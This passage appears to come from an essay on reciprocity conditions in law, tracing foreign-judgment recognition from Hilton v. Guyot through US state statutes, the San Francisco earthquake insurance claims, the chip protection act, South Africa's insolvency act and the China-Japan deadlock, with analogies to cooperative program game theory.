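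They prove that such devices can support any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could expect while the others were punishing it, including outcomes that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off. The result depends on withholding information from a player that breaks the plan. Earlier devices disclosed information unconditionally, so that player could use it against those trying to punish it, and fewer outcomes could be supported.

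Like CliqueBot, a device that requires an exact match rejects honest devices that someone else wrote. To avoid this weakness, Di Giovanni and Clifton also built a version from Oesterheld's simulation method, which responds to what the other program does. This version's equilibria are approximate, meaning that a player could gain only a small amount by deviating.

This assumes that players can withhold information but cannot falsify it, and that their commitments bind them. Di Giovanni and Clifton said in 2023 that existing systems lacked these properties, and offered their result as an upper limit on cooperation. Zhou's certificates supply a small part of what is missing. They use a form of digital signature called BBS+, which lets an agent prove one fact in its certificate, such as that it runs an approved model, without revealing its full list of tools. In the war example, that would be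 like proving the army's strength without revealing its weak point. The method works only for facts that a trusted issuer has already certified.

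## The American test for foreign judgments since 1895

A court applying a reciprocity test has to predict what foreign judges would do from their statutes, past decisions and expert opinion, because it cannot run those judges as code or hold their country's promises in escrow. The best-known American attempt is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hilton v. Guyot* (1895), in which a French creditor lost because French courts would not have accepted an American judgment as final. Most American states have since abandoned the test, but five still apply some version of it.

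### A debt for gloves

Charles Fortin & Co. made gloves in Paris and sold them to A. T. Stewart & Co., a New York firm that kept a storehouse and a purchasing agent there. The two firms disputed their accounts, and between 1879 and 1882 they brought eight suits against each other in a Paris commercial court. Fortin won, and won more on appeal. With interest and costs, the debt came to 1,008,783 francs, or about $195,000. By then Stewart had given up its Paris business and had no property left in France, so in 1885 Fortin's liquidator, Gustave Guyot, sued Stewart's partners, Henry Hilton and William Libbey, in a federal court in New York.

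The trial judge treated the French judgment as final, refused to hear the partners' evidence and told the jury to find for Guyot. The partners took the case to the Supreme Court, which rejected three of their objections:

- They argued that the French court had no authority over them, because they had appeared only to save their goods from seizure. The Court replied that they had a storehouse and an agent in Paris and regularly bought large quantities of goods there.
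- They complained that Fortin had testified without an oath or cross-examination, and that the French court had admitted documents an American court would have excluded. The Court replied that this was normal French procedure, and that a difference from American procedure was not enough to discredit a judgment.
- They claimed that one of the contracts broke American customs law. The Court found that they had not clearly offered to prove it, and that it affected only part of the debt anyway.

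The partners also alleged that Fortin had deceived the French courts with false accounts, which those courts had already considered. English judges would have heard the allegation again, but American judges did not allow losing parties to reopen American judgments that way. Justice Horace Gray, who wrote the majority opinion, left the question open because he thought the lack of reciprocity was enough to decide the case.

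The Court held, by five votes to four, that if a country's courts re-examine American judgments, American courts should treat that country's judgments only as evidence that the money is owed. Guyot could have a new trial and use the French judgment to support his claim, but Hilton and Libbey could dispute the whole debt again. On the same day, the Court accepted a Canadian judgment as conclusive because Canadian courts did the same for American ones.

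### How the majority established French practice

Gray started with French legislation. A royal ordinance of 1629 denied foreign judgments any force in France and let French subjects argue their cases again. The later codes allowed enforcement once a French court had declared the foreign judgment enforceable. But they did not specify whether the French court had to retry the dispute first, so it was unclear from their text alone how a French court would treat an American judgment.

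Under French case law, someone who had won a judgment abroad had to prove the whole case again to collect in France. The leading case involved an American judgment. Holker, a French merchant, sued his American business partner, Parker, in Paris. Parker objected that he was a foreigner, and the French courts sent the dispute to America. Holker won $529,949 in a federal court in Massachusetts in 1814, but Parker had no property there and still lived in Paris. When Holker tried to collect in Paris, the courts applied the rule to him, and France's highest civil court, the Court of Cassation, upheld this in 1819. The rule therefore protected an American debtor from a French creditor.

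Because a 76-year-old precedent might have been out of date, Gray added later decisions, including one from 1892 in which the Court of Cassation held that French judges had the right and the duty to re-examine foreign judgments against French citizens. His evidence was unusually good because it included a statute, a precedent involving an American judgment and a consistent line of cases. He had gathered much of it himself from treatises and law journals, because the trial judge had wrongly refused to hear the partners' evidence about French law.

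Gray then surveyed the law of other countries to show that reciprocity had become an international norm. France, Norway, Portugal, Greece, Monaco and Haiti re-examined foreign judgments as a matter of course. Most of continental Europe, along with Egypt, Mexico and much of South America, gave a foreign judgment the same effect that the country issuing it would give to their own judgments.

These countries had very different standards of proof. Russia seemed to require a treaty. The Papal States, under a decree of 1820, presumed reciprocity unless there was a particular reason to doubt it.

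When two countries both make recognition conditional on reciprocity, their rules are circular, like those of two Mirrors in Glass's tournament. Spain's Supreme Court faced this problem in 1888 with a judgment from Mexico, whose code also required reciprocity. The court enforced the judgment, partly because no Mexican court had ever refused a Spanish one. Gray reported the decision but did not discuss the circularity. The problem didn't arise in Guyot's case because France re-examined foreign judgments whatever other countries did.

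### The dissent

Chief Justice Melville Fuller, joined by three other justices, thought French practice was irrelevant. Courts treat a final judgment as conclusive because litigation has to end, and he saw no reason to make an exception for judgments from abroad. Hilton and Libbey had done business in Paris under French law and brought their own claims in the French courts. If they had won there and sued Fortin in New York, Fortin could not have reopened the case. Fuller thought the result should bind them too.

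He also argued that judges have no discretion over whether a judgment is final, and that the government, not the courts, should decide whether the United States answers French practice in kind.

Gray denied that the majority was retaliating against one person for an injustice done to another, and based the rule on mutuality between nations. But the rule still hurt Fortin's side and benefited two debtors whose objections to the French proceedings had mostly failed.

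### New York declines to follow

The Supreme Court's rule did not bind state courts, because federal and state judges at the time each developed their own common law, the body of rules that judges make through their decisions. Pound (1926), writing for New York's highest court, rejected the reciprocity requirement in *Johnston v. Compagnie Generale Transatlantique*.

Johnston held the shipping documents for a cargo shipped from New York to Le Havre. The French shipping line delivered it to someone else, who presented only an office copy of the documents. Johnston sued the line in Paris and lost, then sued again in New York over the same cargo. The lower courts followed the reciprocity rule in *Hilton*, so they re-examined the dispute and ruled for him, even though he had chosen the French court himself.

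Judge Pound reversed the decision and dismissed the claim. He reasoned that a foreign judgment creates private rights, and that a court should respect it because it is persuasive, whatever the foreign country does in return. He called most of Gray's opinion "magnificent dictum", meaning remarks not needed to decide the case, which therefore did not bind later courts. In his view, the fraud allegation alone would have been enough to set the French judgment aside.

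That is a strained reading, since Gray had expressly declined to decide the fraud question and had called reciprocity an independent ground. Pound also made a narrower argument, that *Hilton* concerned a French creditor suing Americans, whereas Johnston was trying to escape a defeat in a court he had chosen. This left some doubt about how much of *Hilton* Pound had rejected, but the New York Appellate Division (1927) soon treated his decision as a refusal to follow *Hilton*.

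For the next twelve years, the effect of a French judgment in New York could depend on whether the case was in state or federal court. The Supreme Court removed the basis for this difference in Erie Railroad v. Tompkins (1938), which held that there is no general federal common law. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* (2025) notes that the Court has never expressly applied *Erie* to foreign judgments, but federal courts assume they must follow the law of the state where they sit. Brand (2012) writes in *Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Judgments*, a guide for federal judges, that there may be an exception for cases that arise under federal law.

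After *Erie*, a foreign judge who wanted to know whether the United States reciprocated had to look at the law of a particular state. In many states, that law was scattered through decades of judicial opinions.

### Statutes for foreign judges to read

By the middle of the twentieth century, most American courts treated foreign judgments generously, but foreign courts often failed to recognise this. *The Uniform Foreign Money-Judgments Recognition Act* (1965), an article in the Michigan Law Review, explains that many courts in civil-law countries, which rely mainly on written codes, looked only at another country's legislation to see how it treated foreign judgments. Few American states had legislation on the subject, so these courts tended to conclude, often wrongly, that a state did not enforce foreign judgments, and then refused to enforce that state's judgments.

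These were false rejections. The states were willing to cooperate, and the evidence was public, but it was in a form that the foreign courts did not consider. DupocBot makes a similar mistake when it defects against a program that would cooperate but whose code is too tangled for its proof search.

The *Uniform Foreign Money-Judgments Recognition Act* (1962) was partly an attempt to fix this. It is a model law that states can choose to adopt, drafted by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws (now the Uniform Law Commission). Its introductory note describes two ways American creditors had been losing abroad. Some foreign courts were not satisfied that the American state would recognise their judgments in return. In other countries, the government had to certify reciprocity to the courts, and creditors could not get the certificate. The National Conference expected that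 foreign courts would be more likely to recognise a state's judgments if the state put its own rules into a statute.

The act makes a final foreign judgment for a sum of money conclusive unless one of nine grounds for refusal applies, such as fraud, lack of notice to the defendant or a court system without impartial tribunals. Six of the nine have a counterpart in Gray's opinion, but the act leaves out reciprocity. Courts may also recognise judgments that the act does not cover.

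The drafters responded to other countries' reciprocity tests with a law that contained no such test. An unconditional policy passes the usual reciprocity test and is the easiest kind for a foreign court to verify. A reciprocity condition would have made a state's treatment of foreign judgments depend on the foreign court's practice.

The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Foreign-Country Money Judgments Recognition Act* (2005) revised the 1962 act but still did not require reciprocity. It also specified that the creditor must show that the act covers the judgment, and that the debtor must prove any ground for refusing it. By May 2026, 29 states and the District of Columbia had adopted the 2005 act, and nine other states still used the 1962 version, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Foreign Judgments*.

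Brand reports that one of the main reasons states adopted these acts was to satisfy foreign reciprocity tests, because a foreign court can follow a statute more easily than an explanation of American common law. The benefit is plausible, but that doesn't show how many more American judgments foreign courts enforced as a result.

### The American Law Institute's proposal

In 2005, the year the Uniform Law Commission again left reciprocity out, the American Law Institute tried to bring it back through a federal statute that would replace the states' separate rules. The institute is a private organisation of judges, lawyers and scholars that drafts legal texts. Its project page, *Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Judgments*, calls reciprocity the most controversial issue. The members voted narrowly to include it, but Congress never enacted the statute.

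The proposal put the burden of proof on the debtor resisting enforcement, who had to show "substantial doubt" that the foreign country's courts would enforce comparable American judgments. If that country's practice was unknown, the creditor would therefore win.

That standard is easier for a debtor to meet than having to prove that the foreign court would probably refuse to enforce an American judgment. If the evidence suggests a 60% chance of enforcement, a debtor who had to prove probable refusal would lose. But the 40% chance of refusal might well count as substantial doubt, and then the debtor would win. The proposal thus favoured creditors when there was no evidence, but could favour debtors when the evidence was mixed.

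According to its commentary, the Institute intended the condition to give other countries a reason to commit to enforcing American judgments, not to reduce the number of foreign judgments that succeed.

### Fairness, bargaining power and their cost

In *Reciprocity and the Hague Judgments Convention* (Transnational Litigation Blog, 2024), John Coyle sets out the case for and against reciprocity. One argument for it is fairness between countries. If Norway refused to enforce American judgments, it would seem wrong for American courts to enforce Norwegian ones. The other argument is bargaining power, since Norway might change its law to make its own judgments enforceable in the United States.

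The fairness argument is about how countries treat each other, but the people who win or lose are private litigants. A creditor who spent years winning a case in Norway cannot change Norwegian law, and would have to sue again in an American court. Judges would also have to predict what foreign courts would do, often with little evidence.

An American court loses nothing itself when it enforces a judgment from a country that doesn't reciprocate, unlike a player who cooperates with a defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The debtor pays what another court has already found to be due. A reciprocity condition therefore does little to protect the court that applies it, and bargaining power is the stronger reason to have one.

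Reciprocity rules have sometimes worked as a bargaining tool, as when California changed its law in 1907 to satisfy German courts. But Coyle finds no evidence that they work consistently. They are most likely to succeed when a group of creditors with large unpaid judgments organises and lobbies its own government. If only a few creditors lose small sums each year, the government may never hear from them, and the law stays the same.

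### The states that still require reciprocity

Sources disagree about how many states have a reciprocity rule, largely because the laws have changed. In 2012 Brand counted eight: Florida, Georgia, Idaho, Maine, Massachusetts, North Carolina, Ohio and Texas. The blog's primer, updated in May 2026, lists five: Arizona, Florida, Massachusetts, Ohio and Texas. New Hampshire requires reciprocity only for Canadian judgments. Maine dropped its requirement in 2021, when it replaced the 1962 act with the 2005 one. Arizona adopted its rule after Brand's count; the Arizona Supreme Court notes that the state's courts relied on common law alone until 2015.

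The five states attach different consequences to a lack of reciprocity:

| State | If the foreign country does not reciprocate |
|---|---|
| **Massachusetts** | The court must refuse recognition |
| **Florida, Ohio, Texas** | The court may refuse recognition |
| **Arizona** | The uniform act does not apply, but the court may still recognise the judgment under comity |

The burden of proof varies too. A Texas court may refuse recognition for lack of reciprocity only if someone establishes that the foreign country does not recognise comparable Texas judgments, according to the statute as quoted in The Texas Lawbook. In Arizona, the creditor has to establish that the act applies, according to FindLaw's *Arizona Revised Statutes Title 12. Courts and Civil Proceedings § 12-3252*. The act excludes countries without a similar "reciprocal law", so the creditor has to address reciprocity first.

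No one seems to have published a count of how often these rules have decided a case. The Texas Lawbook mentions numerous cases that discuss reciprocity, but a court can discuss the rule without refusing a judgment because of it. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Nigerian Judgment Satisfies Arizona's Reciprocity Requirement* describes the courts in all five states as fairly forgiving. They consider how the foreign country treats American judgments in general, or whether it would probably enforce one in future. None has insisted on an actual case in which the country enforced a judgment from the court's own state.

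In a 2020 case about a Dutch judgment, Arizona's Supreme Court held that a country's case law can count as a "reciprocal law". It thereby avoided the mistake of foreign courts that had looked only for a statute when assessing American states.

### A Nigerian loan in Arizona

Even a forgiving test can be hard to apply, as *Ejeh v. Ali* showed in July 2025. Emmanuel Ejeh, who lives in Nigeria, lent $100,000 to his cousin Anthony Ali in Arizona, who repaid about $5,800. Ejeh won a judgment in Nigeria and asked an Arizona court to recognise it. The Arizona Court of Appeals found that Nigeria had a statute on foreign judgments, held that this satisfied the reciprocity requirement, and recognised Ejeh's judgment.

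According to the blog's analysis, the main part of the Nigerian statute applies only to countries that Nigeria's Minister of Justice has designated as reciprocating, and the minister appears never to have designated any. Nigerian courts have instead relied on a transitional provision, which one of them used in 2008 to register a judgment from Virginia. But a creditor who uses it has only twelve months from the date of the judgment, unless a Nigerian court grants more time.

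Ejeh filed in Arizona about 21 months after his Nigerian judgment. If he had been bringing an Arizona judgment to Nigeria, he would have missed the deadline and needed an extension that the Nigerian court was free to refuse. Arizona's Supreme Court had said the test required assurance that the foreign country would recognise an Arizona judgment "if circumstances were reversed". On that reading, Ejeh's judgment might have failed the test.

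The Court of Appeals did not consider any of this, perhaps because Ali seems to have represented himself and did not raise it. The result was probably fair to Ejeh, who was owed the money. But it depended on a reading of Nigerian law that a good lawyer could have challenged, so a debtor who could afford one might have won on the same facts.

A court may also not consider reciprocity if the debtor doesn't raise it. Kansas is one of twelve states that have adopted neither uniform act, and its courts still use *Hilton* as a guide. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Enforcing Foreign Judgments in Non-Uniform Act States* describes a federal court in Kansas that recognised a judgment from Belize under *Hilton* without asking how Belize treats American judgments. The debtor had apparently not raised the issue.

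### The Hague Judgments Convention

A treaty can make this kind of inquiry unnecessary, because each country promises in advance to enforce the others' judgments. The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019 does this for many civil and commercial cases. By March 2026 it covered 33 members of the HCCH, the intergovernmental organisation behind the treaty, including one country where it had not yet taken effect (Conflict of Laws, *HCCH Monthly Update March 2026*, 2026).

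On 2 March 2022 the United States signed HCCH's *Convention of 2 July 2019 on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Judgments* (2019), but it appears not to have joined by late 2026. The official status table still showed no American ratification in June 2026.

Part of the difficulty is that state law now governs foreign judgments. Louise Ellen Teitz explains in EAPIL's *The US Signs the Hague Judgments Conventions* (2022) that the United States signed a related treaty, on agreements about which court should hear a dispute, in 2009 but had still not ratified it. The main obstacle was disagreement over whether to implement it through federal law alone or through a mix of federal and state law.

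The Uniform Law Commission's executive committee has recommended ratifying the convention, provided creditors can still use state law where the results would be consistent with the convention. Coyle points out that this would weaken other countries' incentive to join. Indonesia, for example, refuses to enforce foreign judgments as a matter of national policy. An Indonesian creditor could still collect in North Carolina under the 2005 uniform act, so Indonesia would gain little from joining the convention or changing its law.

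Adding a federal reciprocity condition might not persuade Indonesia to change its policy either. Few creditors try to enforce Indonesian judgments in the United States, so few would lobby for change. Indonesia has not changed its policy even though China, which has long required reciprocity, bought $67.7 billion of its exports in 2022, compared with $31.6 billion for the United States.

If Congress wanted a reciprocity condition anyway, it could limit recognition to countries that have joined the convention. That would be easy to check, but as of 2024 it would have excluded Canada, Japan and Australia. Coyle also describes a less drastic option: the State Department could keep a public list of countries that enforce American judgments. Litigants would then not have to pay experts on foreign law, and judges would not have to guess. A foreign government would also be more likely to notice its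 absence from an official list than a ruling by a single state judge.

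## German, American and South African laws that rewarded reciprocating countries

The best argument for a reciprocity condition in law is that it might persuade the other country to change. Three laws with such conditions had very different results. A German rule led California to rewrite its own law soon after a disaster. After the United States passed a law on computer chips, Japan and Europe adopted similar ones. A South African insolvency law had still not taken effect after more than twenty years because the government had not named any country to which it would apply.

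### Insurers beyond California's reach

In the late nineteenth century, Germany required its courts to refuse judgments from places that did not enforce German ones. California had no pressing reason to respond until 18 April 1906, when an earthquake and the fires that followed destroyed about 28,000 buildings in San Francisco.

*Six Bits or Bust*, James's history of the lawsuits, reports that insurers had covered more than $250 million of property in the city. Some policies excluded losses caused by an earthquake, and it was unclear whether this applied to a fire that an earthquake had started. Fifty-nine companies refused to pay all or a large part of what their customers claimed, and many offered 75 cents on the dollar. Leonard's *Insurance history snippet* recounts that four German insurers ignored the claims and left the United States.

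Winning in court was not always enough to collect from a foreign insurer. In September 1906, Levi Strauss Realty sued the Transatlantic Fire Insurance Company of Hamburg. The policy had no earthquake exclusion, so the insurer relied on a California statute that excused people from obligations when a superhuman event prevented them from performing. The judge ruled that the statute did not excuse anyone from paying money, and directed the jury to award $10,000 plus interest. But the insurer had no assets in California, so Levi Strauss Realty would have to sue again in Germany.

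By then the policyholders had organised. A Policy Holders' League helped publicise which insurers had paid, and that autumn the mayor and a policyholders' committee travelled separately to Europe to press for payment. James calls the trips ineffectual.

In 1907 California changed its law so that its creditors could ask German courts to recognise their judgments. The state's code, as quoted in *The United States of America and Agreements on Reciprocal Enforcement* (1953), gave a final foreign judgment the same effect as a Californian one, provided the foreign court had authority under its own country's law. The code went much further than the Supreme Court had in *Hilton*. It had no reciprocity condition, so a French creditor could also benefit from a change California had made to satisfy German judges.

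### Did the policyholders collect?

On Transnational Litigation Blog, John Coyle calls the episode a "spectacular success" for the German law, with judgments worth millions of dollars at stake. California did agree to recognise German judgments, as Germany wanted, but there is much less evidence that the new law got the policyholders the money they wanted.

The 1953 article cites an August 1910 letter from the US Secretary of State to a German diplomat about German courts that had not recognised California judgments against the insurers. California's new law was then about three years old. If the courts refused before 1907, their refusals were the problem California had set out to fix. If they refused afterwards, California had met the German condition and its creditors had received nothing in return, so California would have been cooperating with a defector, in the terms of the Prisoner's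 Dilemma.

Leonard reports that insurers paid San Francisco policyholders $225 million, which is 90% of the $250 million in property that James says was insured. Other histories also put the share recovered at about 90%. Insurers of all nationalities therefore left roughly $25 million unpaid, so the amount German insurers left unpaid must have been smaller. It is unclear how much of the money recovered, if any, came through California judgments that German courts recognised.

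Policyholders could also sue the insurers in their home countries, without needing a German court to recognise a foreign judgment. Röder found in *Risiko oder Gefahr* that the policyholders' representatives sued for millions in German, Austrian and Swiss courts as well as in America. Nearly all the insurers' attempts to resist the claims failed. Most policies lacked a watertight exclusion, and few insurers could prove that the earthquake had caused a particular loss.

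Under the German rule, a policyholder therefore faced the expense and risk of a second trial. This was a smaller loss than the whole claim, but it could still be heavy. James mentions a claimant who pursued the Rhine & Moselle insurance company, and then a series of German governments, into the 1950s.

### Why California's legislature acted

*Rethinking Judgements Reciprocity* (Coyle, 2014) argues that a government's response to a reciprocity law often depends on how interest groups in its own country react. San Francisco's policyholders were unusually well placed to apply pressure. Thousands had lost property in the same city in the same week, and many had claims against the same few companies. They had formed a league and sent a delegation abroad before the legislature acted. There was probably little opposition, because the Californians who stood to lose were those whom German creditors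 would sue in future, and few of them could have known that they would be sued.

Munich Re, a German company that insures other insurers, had lost 11 million marks in San Francisco. According to Röder, Johannes Kaempf, a liberal member of the German parliament, persuaded parliament to write an earthquake exclusion into a new law on insurance contracts. Kaempf was secretly acting as a member of Munich Re's supervisory board.

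California did not respond to the German rule for years, until a catastrophe gave enough Californians a reason to care. Coyle doubts that such conditions arise often. According to an abstract that Cuniberti (2013) posted in *Coyle on Judgments Reciprocity*, Coyle collected reported cases and federal complaints to see who would lose if the United States adopted a national reciprocity condition. Creditors in many of the countries that refuse American judgments would lose little or nothing, so they would have no reason to lobby.

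Most American states enforce foreign judgments without requiring reciprocity, so their court records are less likely to miss creditors who never sue because they expect to lose. If few creditors from a country sue in these states, they probably have little to collect.

A more serious weakness is that Coyle drew his conditions from historical successes, so he would have missed any creditors who were just as well organised but failed to persuade their governments to act.

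### Chip designs and credit for progress

The layered pattern of a computer chip takes a lot of work to design but much less to copy. The US Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984 gave designers a right to stop others from copying this pattern, which the law calls a mask work. At a hearing recorded in the U.S. Senate's *Issues Confronting the Semiconductor Industry* (1987), a senator called this protection the first wholly new form of intellectual property in over a century. The Act's drafters wanted it to become the worldwide standard, so it generally protected foreign designs only if the foreign country protected American ones.

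A strict version of this condition would at first have produced false rejections. The right was new, so other countries did not yet have a matching law and would have needed time to pass one. Until then, their companies would have had no protection in America, even if their governments were willing to reciprocate.

Congress avoided this by letting the Secretary of Commerce grant interim protection. *Public Law 100-159* (1987) later described this power as covering designs from countries making "good faith efforts and reasonable progress" towards protecting American designs, by treaty or legislation.

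The act's interim protection also gave a small group of companies a direct interest in reciprocity. A company that had never had protection in America might not have lobbied for it, but once it had protection that depended on its own parliament's progress, it had a reason to complain if the parliament stopped. In California, companies had gained such an interest only because of an earthquake.

Japan passed its own law on chip layouts in May 1985, about six months after the American act. In December 1986 the European Community adopted a directive that required its member states to protect chip designs by 7 November 1987. The Commerce Secretary's original three-year power to grant interim protection was due to expire at about the same time, which suggests that the directive's drafters had the American condition in mind.

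Countries with chip industries also had reason to protect their own designers, whatever the United States did. Meanwhile, American chip makers were pressing their government to act against Japan over trade. The Reagan Library's *Memorandum for the United States Trade Representative* (1986) records that their industry association filed a formal complaint on 14 June 1985, and that the two governments reached an agreement on the semiconductor trade the following summer. Japan had already passed its chip law when the complaint was filed, so the complaint cannot have prompted the law, though the trade friction behind it may have helped.

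The reciprocity condition therefore probably had more effect on when these countries legislated than on whether they did. Some of them might eventually have protected chip designs without it, but the European deadline would then have been unlikely to fall so close to the American one.

A country that gets credit for progress can keep making progress without ever finishing. A deadline limits this only if people expect it to hold. Congress renewed the interim arrangement in 1987 and again in the *Semiconductor International Protection Extension Act of 1991*. The second renewal suggests that some countries still depended on interim protection nearly seven years after the original act, and it gave them less reason to hurry.

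### South Africa's empty list

If a company fails in London and owns a warehouse in Cape Town, the liquidator, who collects what the company still owns and divides it among the creditors, needs a South African court's help to sell the warehouse. In 1997 a United Nations commission published a model law that gives courts a standard procedure for such cases. South Africa adopted a version in its Cross-Border Insolvency Act of 2000. According to the preamble published by the South African Department of Justice, the country had co-sponsored the General Assembly resolution that recommended the model law.

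The South African version adds a condition that the model law lacks. According to the law firm CMS, the act applies only to countries that the Minister of Justice designates, subject to reciprocal treatment by those countries.

LEX Africa (2022), a network of African law firms, described the act as "stillborn and inoperative" more than 20 years after it was passed. The minister had not designated any countries. A research project at the University of Pretoria, *The future of Cross-Border Insolvency Act 42 of 2000*, names the reciprocity clause as one of the main reasons.

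South African courts have instead used the common law to decide whether to recognise a representative appointed in foreign insolvency proceedings, according to Baker McKenzie's *Global Restructuring & Insolvency Guide* (2017). The London liquidator can therefore still ask for help, but has to rely on principles that judges have developed. The act would have set out procedures for local and foreign creditors. It would also have let a foreign representative ask a court to undo earlier transfers of the debtor's property, for example if the directors had moved the warehouse into a relative's name.

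The condition gave other countries almost no reason to change. A country that adopts the model law as drafted already helps South African liquidators without requiring anything in return. Its parliament can do nothing more to qualify, because the remaining step is a decision by a minister in Pretoria. The act works like a DupocBot that never starts its proof search and so by default refuses to cooperate with anyone, including counterparts that would cooperate.

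The common law also makes exclusion from the list less harmful. A foreign liquidator who can get help under the common law has little reason to campaign for designation, and the remaining losses are spread over unrelated bankruptcies. Indonesian creditors are in a similar position because they can already collect under American state law.

LEX Africa points out that the government could remove the designation requirement. This would give up whatever bargaining power the requirement was meant to provide, but it has provided none, since no countries have been designated.

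### When a condition changes conduct

The three laws differ on the points that seem to have mattered most:

| | German rule and California | American chip act | South African insolvency act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who lost from exclusion** | Policyholders with large claims | Foreign chip companies | Scattered creditors and liquidators |
| **What the counterpart had to do** | Honour German judgments | Protect American chip designs | Treat South Africa reciprocally, then await designation |
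| **Who had to act** | California's legislature | The foreign government | South Africa's own minister |
| **Credit for partial progress** | None | Interim protection | None |
| **Result** | New law in 1907 | New laws in Japan and Europe | No country designated by 2022 |

Credit for partial progress cannot be essential, because California changed its law without it. Such credit is most useful when compliance takes years. California's legislature could meet the German demand by passing one law, whereas the European Community had to agree on a directive and then wait for each member state to implement it.

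A concentrated loss helps only if the people who suffer it can influence whoever has to act. San Francisco's policyholders could vote against their legislators, but a London liquidator shut out by South Africa's list would have to lobby a minister there. A British government that wanted to help could only ask South Africa to change the list.

Those who comply also have to receive the promised reward. If German courts kept refusing California's judgments after 1907, other American states had good reason not to copy California. Interim protection reduces this risk because it gives a country part of the benefit before it has finished changing its law.

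Three cases are too few to show which of these conditions is necessary. A lot of money was also at stake in both successes. German insurers owed San Franciscans large sums, and Japanese and European chip companies wanted to sell in the United States.

For AI agents, who can act is likely to matter most. When one company's purchasing agent refuses to share test results with another's, the second agent may lack the authority to change its own sharing policy. Its owner can change the policy, but will not do so unless the agent passes on the refusal and the reason for it. An agent that explains what it would accept in return is therefore more likely to change its counterpart's conduct than one that simply refuses.

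## Chinese, Japanese and German courts waiting for a first precedent

South Africa's insolvency act stalled because no minister started the list of countries. Chinese courts came to apply a rule that can stall in a similar way, though it requires no list. When no treaty covered a foreign judgment, the creditor had to show that the foreign country had already enforced a Chinese one. This is called precedent-based, or de facto, reciprocity.

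The rule resembles tit for tat, except that a court waiting for a precedent refuses first and then copies its counterpart. It will cooperate with a country that goes first, but two countries that both wait will refuse each other forever, even if each would willingly reciprocate. Löb's theorem lets two proof-searching programs avoid this deadlock, but a court that requires a precedent needs an actual case, which a proof cannot replace.

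### A test that few judgments could pass

China's Civil Procedure Law lets courts recognise foreign judgments under a treaty or the principle of reciprocity, but does not define reciprocity. Zhang and Chen, in *Reciprocity is key for recognition of foreign judgments*, conclude from the cases that the applicant bears the burden of proof.

Until 2013 the test was even stricter in practice. Elbalti (2020), in *Some Thoughts on the Sino-Japanese Reciprocal Recognition Dilemma*, found that Chinese courts usually concluded that there was no reciprocity just because there was no treaty. They refused judgments from the United Kingdom and Australia, although neither country required reciprocity to recognise Chinese judgments.

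Some Chinese scholars attributed the refusals to the lack of a precedent, but a precedent did not always lead to recognition. In 2011 a Shenzhen court refused a South Korean judgment even though, according to Elbalti, the creditor had submitted proof that a Korean court had recognised a Chinese judgment. Zhang and Chen see no sign of such proof in the written decision.

### Dalian, Osaka and Tokyo

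The deadlock with Japan began with a private loan from Akira Gomi to a Japanese company. A Japanese court ordered the company and its director to repay 140 million yen. The director did not pay, but had invested 4.85 million yuan in a seafood company in Dalian, in north-eastern China. A second Japanese court ordered the transfer of that investment to Gomi. The seafood company refused to comply, so Gomi applied to a court in Dalian.

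*名誉棄損で慰謝料を命じた中国判決について、相互保証がないことを理由に日本で執行を認めなかったケース (1)* (Kiyokawa and Awazu, 清河 and 粟津, 2015) reprints the documents in Japanese. China's Supreme People's Court advised that China and Japan had neither a treaty nor a reciprocal relationship, but did not explain how it had reached the second conclusion. The Dalian court dismissed Gomi's application in November 1994 and charged him 200 yuan. Both the creditor hurt by the refusal and the debtor it protected were Japanese.

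Japanese courts did not require a precedent. Their old rule, from 1933, required the foreign country's conditions for recognizing judgments to be the same as Japan's or more lenient. In 1983 Japan's Supreme Court pointed out that if a country with more lenient conditions had the same rule, it would refuse Japanese judgments because Japan's conditions were stricter, and Japan would then have to refuse its judgments too. Two countries with this rule could therefore cooperate only if their conditions matched.

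The Supreme Court replaced the rule with a requirement that the two sets of conditions not differ in any important respect. Elbalti (2019), in *Foreign Judgments Recognition and Enforcement in Civil and Commercial Matters in Japan*, explains that a creditor need only show that the foreign country is likely to recognise Japanese judgments. In 1998 a Tokyo court enforced a German judgment on this basis. Kojima (小嶋), in *国際民商事紛争の解決について*, quotes the court's warning that Japanese courts should not readily be the first to close their doors merely because they lacked a German precedent.

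China was the exception. A court in Shandong had ruled on an investment dispute, and the Osaka courts had to decide whether that ruling settled the matter. The Osaka District Court found in July 2002 that China and Japan had reciprocity, but the Osaka High Court reversed this in April 2003. The High Court relied on the Supreme People's Court's advice and the Dalian refusal, and had no example of a Chinese court recognising a Japanese commercial judgment. The Shandong ruling therefore had no effect in Japan, and the parties could litigate again. The following year, a Beijing court declined even to accept a Japanese judgment as evidence.

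The next attempt came from Xia Shuqin, a survivor of the Nanjing massacre, who had brought a defamation suit against the author and publisher of a Japanese book that disputed her account. In 2006 a court in Nanjing awarded her 800,000 yuan, or about 12 million yen, and she asked the Tokyo District Court to enforce the award. In July 2014 the Tokyo court asked her side to look for any case in which China had recognised a foreign judgment on the basis of reciprocity. They reported finding none.

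A Wuhan court had set a precedent eight months earlier by recognising a German insolvency decision, but Elbalti notes that nobody had published the ruling and few people had discussed it. The Tokyo court refused Xia's application in March 2015. It expected Chinese courts to keep refusing Japanese judgments because they follow the Supreme People's Court's published advice. The Tokyo High Court upheld the decision that November. The advice about one man's loan had now counted against two Chinese judgments, and Chinese courts could cite both refusals against Japanese creditors.

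### If Japan had gone first

The Tokyo District Court asked whether China would recognise a Japanese judgment at the time. It could have asked whether China would do so once Japan had recognised a Chinese one. This second question is closer to the test used by the program described earlier, which looks for a proof of "if I cooperate, the counterpart will cooperate". When the counterpart copies the other side, the answer can be no to the first question and yes to the second. Kojima cites scholars who argue for this reason that the Japanese rulings should change. They argue that Japan could create reciprocity by going first, because China recognises judgments from countries that have recognised its own.

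The Tokyo High Court was not persuaded by a similar point. It could not be sure that the Dalian court had refused only because Japan had no precedent, and thought that Chinese law might leave judges free to weigh all the circumstances. Kojima objects that Chinese courts have decided these cases purely on precedents. But in 2015 there was little evidence for that. Chinese courts had refused Korean judgments in 2011 and again that April, although Korea had a precedent, so Japan might have enforced a Chinese judgment first and still had its own refused.

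### Berlin's first move

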